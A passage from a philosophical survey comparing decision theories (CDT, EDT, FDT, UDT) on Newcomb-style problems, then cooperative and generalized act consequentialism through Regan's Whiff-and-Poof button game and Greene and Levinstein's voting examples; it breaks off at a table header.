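But this grades signing, at the time she signs. It doesn't settle whether she should leave the $1,000 if she has only resolved to. In Schwarz's terms, if she follows CDT, the plan to leave it is choosable before the predictor examines her, but it isn't implementable once she sees the million. And under UDT, she should act on the best policy even if she never adopted it, so there may be no act of adoption to grade.

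Treating a plan as one large act raises its own problems. Pollock notes that work on planning by autonomous agents usually assumes that we can compare plans by their expected values. He argues that this is incompatible with classical decision theory, which people often cite to justify it. Anyone who wants to defend comparing plans this way must therefore first show that classical theory is wrong where the two conflict.

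Causal decision theorists face a version of this conflict. Spencer (2022), in *An argument against causal decision theory*, proposes the Guaranteed Principle, a principle about rational preferences that the usual formulations of causal decision theory (CDT) violate in a problem with several successive choices. Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, attributes the violation to a discrepancy in how causal theorists usually value present and future acts. Rothfus's version of CDT removes this discrepancy and satisfies the principle in Spencer's problem.

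A game like Gallow's, with two doors, shows how such a discrepancy can arise. A predictor who is right 80% of the time has put $100 behind the door he expects Nora not to choose. She has no idea which door that is. Suppose that today she can open door 1, open door 2 or take $40. By CDT's formula, each door is worth 0.5 × $100 = $50, so she opens one. Now suppose that she must decide today whether to take the $40 or play tomorrow, when she would choose a door. Today she can only predict which door she would choose, and she is 80% confident that it will be empty. Playing is therefore worth 0.2 × $100 = $20, so she takes the $40.

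She can remove the discrepancy by valuing "play, then open door 1" as she would value opening door 1 today. The plan is then worth $50, and she plays in both cases. This makes her consistent, but people who play win $20 on average, and she could have had $40.

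## Is the dispute over Newcomb's problem about what to grade?

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene argues that a one-boxer and a two-boxer can disagree about Newcomb's problem even if they share a causal idea of expected utility. The two-boxer asks what the act of one-boxing causes, while the one-boxer asks what results from following a theory that recommends it. Philosophers usually present the dispute as one between two formulas for expected utility.

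### Acts and theories as treatments

Greene compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a drug. The pharmacist changes one thing, the *independent variable*, keeps everything else that might matter the same, and measures the effect on, for example, patients' health. A decision theorist can run such a test in imagination and measure how well people achieve their goals, but she has to choose whether the independent variable is the act or the decision theory.

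In Joyce's example, a psychologist makes his deposits on Friday and offers people a thousand-dollar bill on Monday. A test of acts could use a thousand people who already have the million and a thousand who don't, with half of each group taking the bill and half refusing it. Among people with the million, takers end up with $1,001,000 and refusers with $1,000,000. Among the others, takers get $1,000 and refusers get nothing. Takers end up $1,000 ahead in both groups, and they still would if the psychologist told everyone about the deposits before they chose.

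To test theories, we have to start before Friday, by giving half the people a theory that recommends refusing the bill and the other half one that recommends taking it. The psychologist then makes his forecasts. If he is usually right, the refusers end up far richer on average. Like the test of acts, this test measures a causal effect, because the theory a person is given helps to cause the forecast.

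Greene also describes an experiment that would suit EDT. It compares the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers without holding the forecast fixed. This measures a correlation, which wouldn't be enough to show that a drug works, but followers of EDT already deny that rational choice depends on causes.

The idea of starting from results comes from Thomas Schelling's 1960 book on game theory. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. According to Greene, players who followed standard game theory would pick at random and win half the time. People do much better, because most say heads. Schelling thought that the rule that works best is a rational rule, whatever its justification. Greene wants decision theorists to find out what succeeds before they look for axioms.

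### Experimenting on someone who may be mistaken

Most decision theorists think that what an agent should do depends on what she believes, even if she is wrong, whereas an experiment shows what really happens. In his original story, Nozick says only that you have enormous confidence in the predictor. That confidence might be misplaced, so it doesn't follow that one-boxers would get rich. Greene considers this the largest obstacle to his approach.

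He answers that we should experiment on a world where the agent's beliefs are accurate. We first describe everything in her view of the situation that bears on the choice, including her probabilities and causal beliefs. We then imagine a situation that matches this description and work out the average results. If Nora is 99% confident that the forecast is right, forecasts in the imagined trial are right 99% of the time. Greene points out that philosophers already reason this way whenever they say that one-boxers tend to be richer.

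The same method deals with the smoking lesion. Nora believes that neither her choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion. So in the imagined trial, a process unconnected to either gives the lesion to a fixed share of people. Smokers end up with $1,000 more on average, whether we vary people's acts or their theories.

Greene adds that the people in the trial should be able to calculate without limit, and that rewards shouldn't depend on which theory someone follows. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, that doesn't count against CDT, just as poisoning every patient who took a flu treatment wouldn't show that the treatment is worse than a placebo. Newcomb's problem meets the second condition because the predictor pays anyone he expects to one-box, whatever theory they follow. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction with "alphabetical decision theory", under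 which people choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make the theory's followers rich by rewarding only them, but that wouldn't be a fair test.

The method works better in some cases than in others. In the Damascus case, as soon as Nora leans towards Aleppo she should expect Death to be there, so her beliefs give us no settled situation in which to test the two acts. Theories are easier to test. Half of those who buy the unpredictable coin survive and nearly everyone else dies, so a theory that recommends buying it does better. Greene doesn't think the gaps matter much, because even if we sometimes have to choose without knowing any probabilities, we shouldn't ignore them when we do know them.

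### Five problems and five ways of grading

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue Nora from the desert only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 in the city. Dying would cost her the equivalent of $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Under both CDT and EDT, she should keep the money once she is safe. If she knows she follows either theory, she can't honestly promise to pay, so he will probably leave her behind.

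If she would pay, she can expect to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. If she wouldn't, she can expect to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

The table compares this case with four others. The predictor and the driver are right 99% of the time, and half of all people have the lesion. In the transparent version, Nora sees that B is full, and she would have taken both boxes if it had been empty. The twins reason exactly alike. Each disposition's value is based on what it would cause if Nora had it before anyone examined her. The outputs column follows FDT and the policies column follows UDT. Where a cell contains two amounts, the amount for the recommended choice comes first.

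| Problem | Acts, by causal expected utility | Acts, by evidential expected utility | Dispositions | Algorithm outputs | Policies, ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque boxes | Take both: $1,000 more | Take B alone: $990,000 vs $11,000 | Take B alone: $990,000 vs $11,000 | Take B alone: $990,000 vs $11,000 | Take B alone: $990,000 vs $11,000 |
| Transparent boxes, B full | Take both: $1,000 more | Take both: $1,001,000 vs $1,000,000 | Take B alone: $990,010 vs $11,000 | Take B alone: $990,010 vs $11,000 | Take B alone: $990,010 vs $11,000 |
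| Hitchhiker, safe in the city | Don't pay: $1,000 more | Don't pay: $0 vs −$1,000 | Pay: −$10,990 vs −$990,000 | Pay: −$10,990 vs −$990,000 | Pay: −$10,990 vs −$990,000 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a twin | Defect: $1,000 more | Cooperate: $1,000,000 vs $1,000 | Depends on how the twins came to be alike | Cooperate: $1,000,000 vs $1,000 | Cooperate: $1,000,000 vs $1,000 |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke: $1,000 more | Don't smoke: $990,000 vs $11,000 | Smoke: $501,000 vs $500,000 | Smoke: $501,000 vs $500,000 | Smoke: $501,000 vs $500,000 |

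CDT treats all these cases as the same problem. Nora can have a sure $1,000, and nothing she does now affects whether she gets something worth a million. The other theories treat the cases differently because their recommendations depend on what connects her choice to the million.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the hitchhiker's problem and the transparent boxes are equivalent, and adding $1,001,000 to every amount in the hitchhiker's row does give the row for the transparent boxes. Yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because the boxes make us picture the money left behind, while the hitchhiker's story makes us picture dying in the desert. Refusing to pay also means betraying someone who saved your life, which may affect people's judgement even though the problem is supposed to be about Nora's own interests.

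The value of a twin's disposition depends on where it came from. If the twins acquired their dispositions separately, changing Nora's alone wouldn't have changed her twin's choice, and being disposed to cooperate would have cost her $1,000. But if both dispositions came from one source, as when someone copies a program, being disposed to cooperate gets her $1,000,000 rather than $1,000. Anyone who runs Greene's kind of trial on twins has to decide whether to give the new theory to one of them or to both. If only one gets it, they no longer reason alike. Someone who grades a function's outputs avoids this question, because the twins share one function.

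Evaluating dispositions also differs from evaluating outputs when the forecast was made before Nora was born. Greene says that no theory Nora could adopt would affect that forecast, so an experiment on such forecasts would test whatever process produces agents like her rather than how well she decides. Under FDT, Nora should still one-box if the predictor modelled the function she now computes.

### What to grade and what to count

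The table supports Greene's account of how a causal one-boxer differs from a causal two-boxer. But EDT doesn't fit this account, because it grades acts, as CDT does, and still recommends taking only B when B is opaque. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about the prisoner's dilemma, where replacing conditional probabilities with causal ones is enough to change the recommendation from cooperating to defecting, while the theory still evaluates acts.

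So there are two separate questions. One is what a theory grades, and the other is which kinds of dependence it counts when it works out the results. If we combine two answers to each, we get four theories:

| What the theory grades, and how | Opaque boxes | Transparent boxes, B full | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts, by what they cause (CDT) | Take both | Take both | Smoke |
| Acts, by what they indicate (EDT) | Take B alone | Take both | Don't smoke |
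| Policies adopted before the forecast, by what they cause | Take B alone | Take B alone | Smoke |
| Policies adopted before the forecast, by what they indicate | Take B alone | Take B alone | Don't smoke |

The last row resembles the evidential version of Meacham's theory. If people with the lesion tend to adopt a policy of smoking, then Nora's adopting a policy of not smoking is good news about her health, even though it does nothing to protect her.

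Three of the four theories recommend one-boxing in the opaque version, so learning that someone one-boxes doesn't tell us why. She may count evidence that CDT ignores, or she may grade something other than the act. To find out whether she grades acts, we can ask whether she would still one-box if she could see the million, or whether she would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker once she was safe in the city. Her choice in the smoking lesion problem would help show whether she counts mere evidence.

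A causal graph shows the same thing. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from Nora's theory or disposition to both the forecast and her act, from the forecast to the contents of box B, and from the act to her winnings. We can sort causal theories by the variable their followers intervene on, that is, the one they set. A follower of CDT intervenes on the act, so the forecast stays the same. Someone who grades dispositions intervenes on the disposition, which affects both the forecast and the act. A follower of FDT adds her decision function to the graph and intervenes on its output. A follower of EDT doesn't intervene, since she asks only what she would learn from the act.

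The graph also shows when it matters what a causal theorist evaluates. Intervening before the act can change the answer only if the intervention affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the act. In Newcomb's problem, that route runs through the forecast. The smoking lesion has no such route, because Nora's theory doesn't affect whether she has the lesion. So wherever causal theorists intervene, they agree that she should smoke.

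Anyone who intervenes earlier has to say how much earlier, and Greene thinks existing theories go wrong here. Gauthier's 1986 proposal is to follow a plan that it was once best to adopt. A plan to one-box was best before the forecast but not after it, and the proposal doesn't specify which time to use. McClennen uses the time when the agent made her resolution, which doesn't help an agent who had no warning. Meacham uses the probabilities the agent would have with no evidence, but someone with no evidence doesn't know what time it is.

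Suppose that an almost perfect predictor makes his forecast at noon on 1 July 2017. Adopting a strategy of one-boxing causes Nora to gain $1 million if she does it before then, and costs her $1,000 if she does it afterwards. By the causal version of Meacham's theory, one-boxing is the better strategy only if her initial probability of adopting it before the forecast is more than about 0.1%. Greene sees no good way to assign this probability. He also argues that the date shouldn't matter, because theories that recommend one-boxing will do equally well at any date. He suggests that FDT might solve the problem because it doesn't rely on causation and time, but he finds none of the earlier theories entirely satisfactory.

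### Imposing a theory on everyone

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often say one decision theory does better than another without defining "better". He takes the viewpoint of a lawmaker who could use education or regulation to make a whole population follow a theory. He writes U(d) for the utility a person would get if the lawmaker imposed theory d, and measures the theory by the average, E(U(d)).

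Like Greene, Sjölander varies the theory rather than the act. His model has separate variables for the theory someone follows, her beliefs about the problem and her act. He proves that if people's beliefs are accurate and a theory affects their utility only through the acts it recommends, CDT does at least as well as EDT and any other theory that makes everybody act alike.

Sjölander also proves that under these assumptions the best theory is what he calls *personal decision theory*, in which each person does what she believes would give her the best results. Suppose that 60% of people are better off smoking and 40% are better off not smoking, and that everyone gets 1 for doing what is better for her and 0 otherwise. He defines CDT as maximising the average for the population, so under CDT everybody smokes and the average is 0.6. Under personal decision theory, everyone does what is better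 for her and the average is 1.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because he assumes that followers of personal decision theory know exactly what each act would do for them. A causal decision theorist would normally let people use whatever they know about themselves. Sjölander suspects that some philosophers already understood causal decision theory this way.

In Newcomb's problem, a theory doesn't affect utility only through the act. It may also show in a person's body language or neural activity, and so affect the forecast. Write x for the small sum, z for the large one, and Δ for the difference that the theory makes to the forecast:

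Δ = P(forecast of two-boxing if everyone follows CDT) − P(forecast of two-boxing if everyone follows EDT)

If followers of EDT one-box, imposing CDT gains each person x and costs her z × Δ on average. So CDT does better than EDT if and only if:

Δ < x/z

With the usual sums, x/z is 0.001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about followers of both theories, Δ is 0.98, so imposing EDT does far better than imposing CDT.

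But suppose the predictor relies only on people's age, sex and education. These may influence which theory people now follow, so his forecasts may be quite accurate. If the lawmaker then gave everyone a different theory, the forecasts would stay the same, so Δ would be 0 and CDT would do better by $1,000. His past record is therefore not enough to show which theory does better, and we also need to know whether his forecasts would change if people's theories did. EDT still favours one-boxing against this predictor, as it does against MacAskill's predictor who goes by nationality, whereas FDT favours two-boxing against both.

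Sjölander's measure can also favour a theory that has people choose at random. Suppose that the predictor's chance of forecasting two-boxing is the square of Nora's chance of doing it. If she took both boxes with a probability of 1 in 2,000, she would lose $0.25 on average from missing the million and gain $0.50 from the extra thousand, so she would do $0.25 better than if she always one-boxed. Someone who follows CDT or EDT misses this tiny gain.

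### What the measure takes for granted

A two-boxer can accept all these figures. Joyce's Rachel agrees that it would have been better to be the refusing type, so she can also agree that a lawmaker should teach people to refuse, if psychologists would notice the difference. But on Monday she isn't choosing a theory for a population, or even for herself on Friday. Sjölander says the right measure depends on the perspective we adopt, and Rachel can say hers is different.

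To get from Greene's measure to a verdict on Rachel's act, we need the premise that an act is rational if the best theory to follow recommends it. Greene openly accepts this premise, saying that for people who test theories, the rational act is the one recommended by a theory with the best results in the trial. This evaluates acts indirectly, which act-graders reject.

Greene defends the premise by arguing that false beliefs, bad luck and lack of ability can all keep people from getting what they want, but it would be odd if being rational could too. So if people have the same goals and don't differ in their beliefs, abilities or luck, whoever tends to do best is the most rational.

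The two-boxer will ask how to remove differences in luck. Wells counts the contents of the box as part of Nora's circumstances, so a fair comparison gives everyone the same contents, and two-boxers win by $1,000. Greene counts the contents as an effect of Nora's theory, so a fair comparison lets them vary. A pharmacist who wants to know the total effect of a drug shouldn't hold fixed anything that the drug changes, so Greene's comparison is right if Nora's theory is the treatment. The two-boxer thinks the treatment is her act. Greene's experiments make this disagreement much clearer, but they can't settle it, because we have to choose the treatment before we can design them.

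Greene also bases an argument on people with limited time and ability. An act has the same results however someone arrived at it, so the best act for a slow thinker is also the best act for a fast one. If we want to know how slow thinkers should decide, we have to compare their ways of deciding. Greene thinks that doing the same for ideal agents would unify the subject. But someone who evaluates acts could use his trials to compare ways of calculating under time pressure and still judge Rachel's act by what it causes.

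Yudkowsky and Soares accuse two-boxers of assuming what they need to prove. Two-boxers often say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, which takes for granted that one-boxing is irrational. Greene agrees that this reply is wrong as it stands, since the predictor rewards people he expects to one-box, whether or not one-boxing is irrational. He thinks two-boxers should accept that rational people end up worse off. But a one-boxer who treats average winnings as the test of rationality also assumes what needs to be proved.

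Choosing the theory whose column has the most plausible verdicts means relying on our intuitions about cases. The LessWrong post *how to not do decision theory backwards* argues against relying on such intuitions, including the intuition that you should obviously cooperate with your copy. They can mislead us, especially in problems much more confusing than games of chance. The hitchhiker case supports this warning, because anyone who would pay the driver and also take both transparent boxes has to explain how the two cases differ.

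Yudkowsky and Soares offer two arguments that don't start from such verdicts. The first is that an agent who could commit herself in advance to leaving the $1,000 would do so, and if it is rational to commit to something, it should be rational to behave as though one had. The second is that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. A follower of EDT violates this principle in the transparent version, where she would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor also foresaw the blindfold, she could expect $990,000 with it and $11,000 without it, so it would be worth up to $979,000 to her.

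The argument about the blindfold counts only against EDT, since a follower of CDT would take both boxes with or without the blindfold. The argument about commitment applies to both theories, but some causal decision theorists reject it. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Simon Burgess, in a 2004 paper, and Joyce, in conversation, hold that it can be rational to commit to an act in advance and rational not to perform it when the time comes. They also say that both arguments get their force from the argument that followers of FDT end up with more utility.

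## What if the best act depends on what others do?

Twins who both defect in the prisoner's dilemma get $1,000 each when they could have had a million. Each twin wants money only for herself, but people who want exactly the same thing can fail in a similar way, even when neither could have done better by changing only her own choice. *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (Regan 1980) uses this fact to argue that a satisfactory moral theory can't evaluate only acts.

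Utilitarians think people should bring about the best consequences. Regan finds two ideas behind this view. One is that each person should do as much good as she can in her circumstances, and the other is that a group of people should do as much good as they can together. He looks for a theory that accounts for both.

### Whiff and Poof

Whiff and Poof are the only two agents in the world. Each has a button, and neither can influence the other. The table shows how good the overall result is:

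| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

Act utilitarianism judges each act by its consequences in the agent's circumstances, and Whiff's circumstances include what Poof does. If both push, both act rightly, because if either had not pushed, the outcome would have been worth 0 instead of 10. But if neither pushes, both still act rightly, because if either had pushed alone, the outcome would have been worth 0 instead of 6. So everyone can do what act utilitarianism requires and still not produce the best result.

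If a combination of acts is the best possible, nobody can improve the result by changing only her own act, so according to act utilitarianism everyone is acting rightly. But everyone can also be acting rightly in a worse combination, if nobody can improve it alone.

J. L. Mackie thought that rational people of goodwill who knew this about each other would both push. Regan agrees that this is obviously what they should do, but denies that act utilitarianism explains why. If Poof doesn't push, for whatever reason, act utilitarianism requires Whiff not to push either. Bringing in Whiff's beliefs doesn't help, because by expected value he should push only if he is more than 37.5% confident that Poof will. If each of them is only 30% confident that the other will push, neither should push.

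Another defence is that the two are in the same position, so the theory must require the same act of both, and pushing is the better act for both to do. Regan answers by changing the results to 3 if both push, 4 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Their positions are still the same, but the best result now requires them to act differently, and so does act utilitarianism.

### Telling everyone to push

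We could instead find the best combination of acts and tell each person to do his part, whatever anyone else does. With the original numbers, Whiff and Poof should then both push, and they get 10 if they both do. But suppose Poof is selfish and won't push. If Whiff follows the rule, the result is 0, but it would have been 6 if he had left his button alone.

Making the rules conditional doesn't solve this. "Push if the other pushes, and otherwise don't" has the same implications here as act utilitarianism, so both can follow it by not pushing. Gerald Barnes proposed that an act is right if it conforms to some ideal set of rules, meaning a set that would produce at least as much good as any other if everyone always followed it. At least two sets qualify:

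| Set of rules | Whiff's rule | Poof's rule |
|---|---|---|
| X | Do whatever Poof does | Push, whatever Whiff does |
| Y | Push, whatever Poof does | Do whatever Whiff does |

If both follow X, or both follow Y, they both push. But if neither pushes, Whiff has followed his rule in X and Poof has followed his rule in Y, so each has acted rightly by Barnes's standard, and the result is 6. If Poof doesn't push, Whiff also acts rightly if he pushes, because he is then following his rule in Y. Regan argues that the theory fails because people add conditions to rules to deal with those who don't comply, but the theory selects rules by imagining that everyone complies.

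### Why a list of acts isn't enough

Regan calls a theory *adaptable* if, in any situation and however many people satisfy it, those people produce the best result they can together, given what everyone else does. Act utilitarianism guarantees the best result that each follower can produce alone, and the rule about doing your part guarantees the best result if everybody follows it. An adaptable theory would guarantee both, as well as the best joint result when only some people follow it, such as seven out of twelve.

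He then proves that no theory can be adaptable if it tells people only which acts to perform. Such a theory marks at least one of Whiff's acts as acceptable for each thing Poof might do, and Whiff satisfies it just by doing an acceptable act. It doesn't matter how he reached his decision. Suppose a theory of this kind, T, is adaptable. We can derive a contradiction in four steps:

1. Suppose Poof doesn't push. If T accepted pushing, Whiff could satisfy it by pushing, and the result would be 0. If Poof satisfied T too, the pair should have got 10. If he didn't, Whiff should have got 6. Either way T wouldn't be adaptable, so T can't accept pushing.
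2. T has to accept something, so it accepts not pushing.
3. By the same reasoning, T accepts Poof's not pushing if Whiff doesn't push.
4. So if neither pushes, both satisfy T and the result is 6. But two people who satisfy an adaptable theory would get 10.

The proof isn't specific to buttons. Regan thinks the same argument applies to voting, paying taxes and saving resources in a shortage, where a person's contribution may be worth making only if enough others make theirs.

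A theory can escape the proof if it requires something besides an act. Regan's deliberately silly example requires each person to push if the other pushes. If the other doesn't push, it requires him not to push and to think of a number greater than any the other thinks of. Whiff and Poof can't both think of the greater number, so they can both satisfy the theory only by pushing, which makes it adaptable in this case. The example shows what kind of addition is needed, but we still want one that makes moral sense.

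An infallible method for working out what act utilitarianism requires wouldn't guarantee that both push. If neither pushes, both may have used the method perfectly, since act utilitarianism requires each not to push when the other doesn't.

### Cooperative utilitarianism

Under Regan's own theory, *cooperative utilitarianism*, each person should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best consequences, given how everyone else behaves. He first sets it out in five steps:

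1. Be ready to do your part in the best joint plan.
2. Find out who else is willing and able to do theirs.
3. Find out what the remaining people are doing, or how they would respond to what the cooperators do.
4. Work out the best joint plan for the cooperators in view of this.
5. Do your part in it.

If Poof selfishly refuses to push, Whiff finds that he is the only cooperator. The best plan for a group of one is not to push, so the outcome is worth 6. If Poof is also a cooperator, the best plan is for both to push. Whiff resembles Gauthier's constrained maximisers, who cooperate only with people they expect to cooperate with them, but he aims at the best overall result rather than his own advantage.

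Now suppose that neither pushes. If both had satisfied the theory, each would have been ready to cooperate, recognised that the other was ready, and seen that they should both push. So at least one of them went wrong at some step. An act utilitarian can't make this criticism, because each did the best he could given what the other did.

Regan considers whether we could drop the steps and require only the act they would lead to. Suppose Whiff and Poof both selfishly choose not to push their buttons. If Whiff had followed the steps, he would have discovered that Poof was selfish and decided not to push. The same is true of Poof, so both have done what the steps would have led them to do, yet they get only 6. Each meets the requirement because the other isn't a cooperator. To rule this out, the theory has to require people to decide in a certain way, not just to act in a certain way. It therefore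 evaluates a way of deciding together with the act that comes from it.

For the same reason, Regan doesn't think people cooperate whenever their acts fit together well. If Whiff and Poof are both selfish, and each pushes because he wrongly believes it will benefit him, they get 10 by accident. To cooperate, they must be trying to reach a result they both value, understand what their acts would lead to, and recognise each other as doing the same. They needn't have thought through every level of what each believes about the other's beliefs, but they mustn't be wrong about any level they have considered.

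### Who counts as a cooperator?

Identifying the other cooperators looks circular. Poof is a cooperator only if he correctly identifies the cooperators, so to tell whether Poof is one, Whiff has to know whether Poof is right about Whiff. But whether Whiff is a cooperator depends on whether Whiff is right about Poof.

Even if both are ready to cooperate and each knows that the other is, one of them may make a mistake. Suppose Poof miscalculates and thinks the best plan is for Whiff alone to push. Whiff pushes, Poof doesn't, and the result is 0, although Whiff has followed all five steps correctly. So Whiff should also check whether Poof has made a mistake. But Poof could make his first mistake during his own check, by wrongly deciding that Whiff has miscalculated and can't be relied on. He then doesn't push, and the result is again 0. Checking the checks could go wrong too, and nobody can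 carry out infinitely many checks. A single check that also covered mistakes made *during that check* would be circular, because whether Whiff passed it would depend on whether Poof did, and vice versa.

Regan's solution is a procedure that people may go round several times. Simplified, it has Whiff do the following:

1. Treat everyone as a possible cooperator, except people who will break off the procedure improperly or fail to act on their own conclusions.
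2. Work out the best plan for this group, given what everyone outside it does.
3. Check whether anyone in the group has made a mistake so far. If so, remove those people and go back to step 2.
4. If not, check whether anyone in the group is going back to step 2 anyway. If so, remove those who aren't, and go back too. Otherwise, do your part in the plan.

This avoids the circle because step 3 covers only earlier mistakes, and step 4 concerns what the others do, not whether they are right to do it. Someone might still make a mistake when repeating the steps, so Whiff repeats them too, to check for one. Regan proves that nobody has to repeat the steps for ever, that people who correctly carry out the procedure identify one another, and that the procedure is adaptable. Whiff needs to know only that Poof's reasoning is sound and that Poof will act on it, so he never has to find out directly whether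 Poof will push.

Once only people who make no mistakes remain, the procedure leaves open whether they all stop or all go round again. Either is correct as long as they all do the same. Act utilitarianism leaves a similar choice open in the button case, but the choice the procedure leaves open does no harm, because every way of satisfying the procedure leads to 10.

The guarantee assumes a lot, because Whiff satisfies cooperative utilitarianism only if his beliefs about Poof are true, and the theory includes no method for forming them. If two well-meaning people each wrongly believe the other is selfish, neither will push their button, which can also happen with two act utilitarians. Regan can say that they have made a mistake, but he can't promise that they will avoid it. For everyday use, he recommends the much simpler approach of judging as well as you can who is willing to cooperate,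 choosing a sensible plan for that group and doing your part.

Requiring a way of deciding can also have bad effects. Regan imagines a mad telepath who will blow up Macy's department store if he detects Whiff using cooperative utilitarianism. Regan's definition of adaptability ignores such effects because it counts only the results of the acts people choose. Whiff could use the theory to decide whether to use it for the button choice, but the telepath might object to that too. Regan concludes that no theory is perfect, because a theory that requires only acts can't be adaptable, and if it requires anything more, someone could punish people for meeting the extra requirement. He thinks his theory comes closer to perfect than its rivals, since such telepaths are very rare and one of them could just as easily punish people for *trying* to follow act utilitarianism.

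### Molly's vote

Greene and Levinstein (2020), in *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides*, also want to explain why people should do their part, but they think a theory can do so while evaluating only acts. In their example, Molly wants Stephen to become president because she thinks he would do more good than Leopold. Getting to the polls is inconvenient, and her vote is very unlikely to decide the election. If she counts only what her vote would cause, she may well conclude that she should stay home. Many people would reply, "What if everyone did that?"

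Rule consequentialists try to capture this reply by evaluating rules. In Brad Hooker's version, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected results if the overwhelming majority of each new generation internalised it. He sets this majority at 90% rather than 100%, because a code that everyone internalised would need no rules for dealing with people who reject it. Greene and Levinstein find the figure arbitrary. They also think the theory answers the wrong question, because Molly wants to know whether to do her part today, not what to teach the next generation.

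Their solution is to use FDT to calculate the value of acts. In *generalized act consequentialism*, the expected value of an act A is:

EU(A) = P(my algorithm outputs A > S₁) × U(A & S₁) + P(my algorithm outputs A > S₂) × U(A & S₂) + …

As before, ">" stands for "if this were so, that would be so", but U now measures how good the outcome is for everyone. If Molly's algorithm had the output "stay at home", other supporters of Stephen who decide similarly would stay at home too. So she should vote if there are enough of them.

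EDT gives some of the same answers, but Greene and Levinstein think it gives them for the wrong reason. Suppose Molly believes that Stephen will probably win only if an economic depression is already inevitable. Voting for him would then be evidence of a coming depression, so EDT may recommend staying at home, even though her vote would not cause one. And if she is certain that Stephen's other supporters will vote, her own choice gives her no evidence about theirs, so EDT gives her no reason to join them.

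The theory can recommend different acts to different people. Umberto is deciding whether to have children. He thinks that half the population decides as he does, and that there will be an environmental catastrophe if more than a third of that half have children. The catastrophe would follow if the output were "have children" for all of them. So the best output is "have children" for the third who most want children and "don't have children" for the rest. Umberto should have children only if he is in that third.

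### Two explanations of doing your part

Greene and Levinstein don't discuss Whiff and Poof, but we can apply their theory to the buttons. If the two share an algorithm, Whiff compares 10 for both pushing with 6 for neither pushing, so he pushes. If their algorithms have nothing in common, he treats Poof's choice as given, just as an act utilitarian would. For a case in between, let s be the probability Whiff gives to Poof making the same choice as him, and suppose that otherwise Poof won't push. Pushing is worth 10 × s and not pushing is worth 6, so Whiff should push if s is above 60%.

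This theory isn't adaptable either. If Poof shares Whiff's algorithm but his finger slips, Whiff will push alone and get 0, as he would under the rule that tells everyone to push. If they decide independently and each doubts the other, neither will push and they will get 6, as they might under act utilitarianism. For exact copies, however, defenders can reject the first step of Regan's proof, where he supposes that Poof doesn't push and considers what Whiff should do, treating Poof's choice as part of Whiff's circumstances. If both choices are outputs of one function, Poof's choice can't be held fixed in this way, because Poof would have pushed if Whiff had.

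I think Greene and Levinstein give the better account of people who can't learn anything about each other's intentions. It is enough that many of the strangers face the same question as Molly and reason about it as she does, even if she doesn't know which of them are willing to do their part. Their theory also explains why she should vote even if she is certain that the others will, which is when free riding is most tempting.

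Regan has the better account of people who reason differently. Whiff might calculate while Poof follows habit, so neither choice depends on the other's algorithm. If neither pushes because each doubts that the other will, both have done what generalized act consequentialism recommends. Regan can still say that they failed, because each was willing to cooperate but did not recognise that the other was too.

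The theories also differ when only some people need to contribute. Regan describes a hundred people who can produce a benefit worth 110 if at least sixty take part. Anyone who doesn't take part can do 1 unit of good elsewhere. The result is 110 if everyone takes part, 100 if nobody does, and 110 + 40 = 150 if exactly sixty do. Cooperative utilitarians should aim for 150, but any sixty people would do, so they have to settle on the same sixty. Regan suggests that each person provisionally choose a plan, check whether the others chose the same one, and try again if they didn't. He admits this isn't remotely practical in most cases. Under generalized act consequentialism, a hundred people who are exactly alike and can't leave their choice to chance would all take part, producing 110. They could do better only if they differed in some way that decided who stays out, as the members of Umberto's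 group differ in how much they want children.

Both theories have to say who belongs to the group. FDT still has no settled account of similarity between algorithms, so Greene and Levinstein let ethicists set the standard to fit their moral convictions. They count this as an advantage, because people who ask "What if everyone did that?" rarely mean literally everyone. But the choice of standard can decide whether an act is permissible. Another of their characters, Jimmy, wants a can of cola from a company whose mining makes local people ill. He should refuse it if enough customers count as deciding like him to make a boycott work, and he may buy it if few do. Letting ethicists choose the standard seems open to the complaint they make about Hooker's 90%. For Regan, who is willing and able to cooperate is a matter of fact, though Whiff may have no way to discover it.

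## Can one theory grade acts, dispositions and procedures together?

Regan gives a single grade to a person's way of deciding and the resulting act. A theorist could instead grade them separately, each by its own results, as global consequentialists do. MacAskill has proposed a version of this view for decision theory, on which Joyce's Rachel could say that she was right to take the thousand-dollar bill but was the wrong sort of person to be.

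### Four accounts of global consequentialism

The view predates its name. Jeremy Bentham thought that motives are good or bad only because of their effects. Henry Sidgwick thought that people might produce more happiness if they often acted from motives other than universal benevolence. Ord compares four modern accounts, by Parfit, by Shelly Kagan, by Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, and by Fred Feldman. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit applies consequentialism to desires, beliefs, the climate and eye colour as well as to acts. Kagan adds sewer systems and suns, and sees no good reason to grade one kind of thing by its results and everything else by its relation to that kind.

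Parfit and Kagan write about the *best* motives and rules but keep "right" and "ought" for acts, whereas Pettit and Smith also write about the *right* motives. Ord thinks this difference could matter, because someone might agree that compassion is the best motive for Jane to have and still claim that the right motives are the godly ones. Many philosophers would answer that only acts can be morally right. Ord replies that everyday remarks such as "You ought to be more considerate" don't seem to be about any particular act.

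The accounts also differ in what they compare. Pettit and Smith compare a person's motives with other motives she might have had, and her act with other acts she might have performed. Feldman compares the whole possible worlds that a person can still bring about, depending on how she lives from now on. On his view, she ought to see to whatever is true in all the best of these worlds, provided that she could still make it false. Without this proviso, a murderer would be obliged to have committed his murder as soon as he had done it, because the murder would have happened in every world still open to him.

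| Account | Grades given to things other than acts | What each thing competes with |
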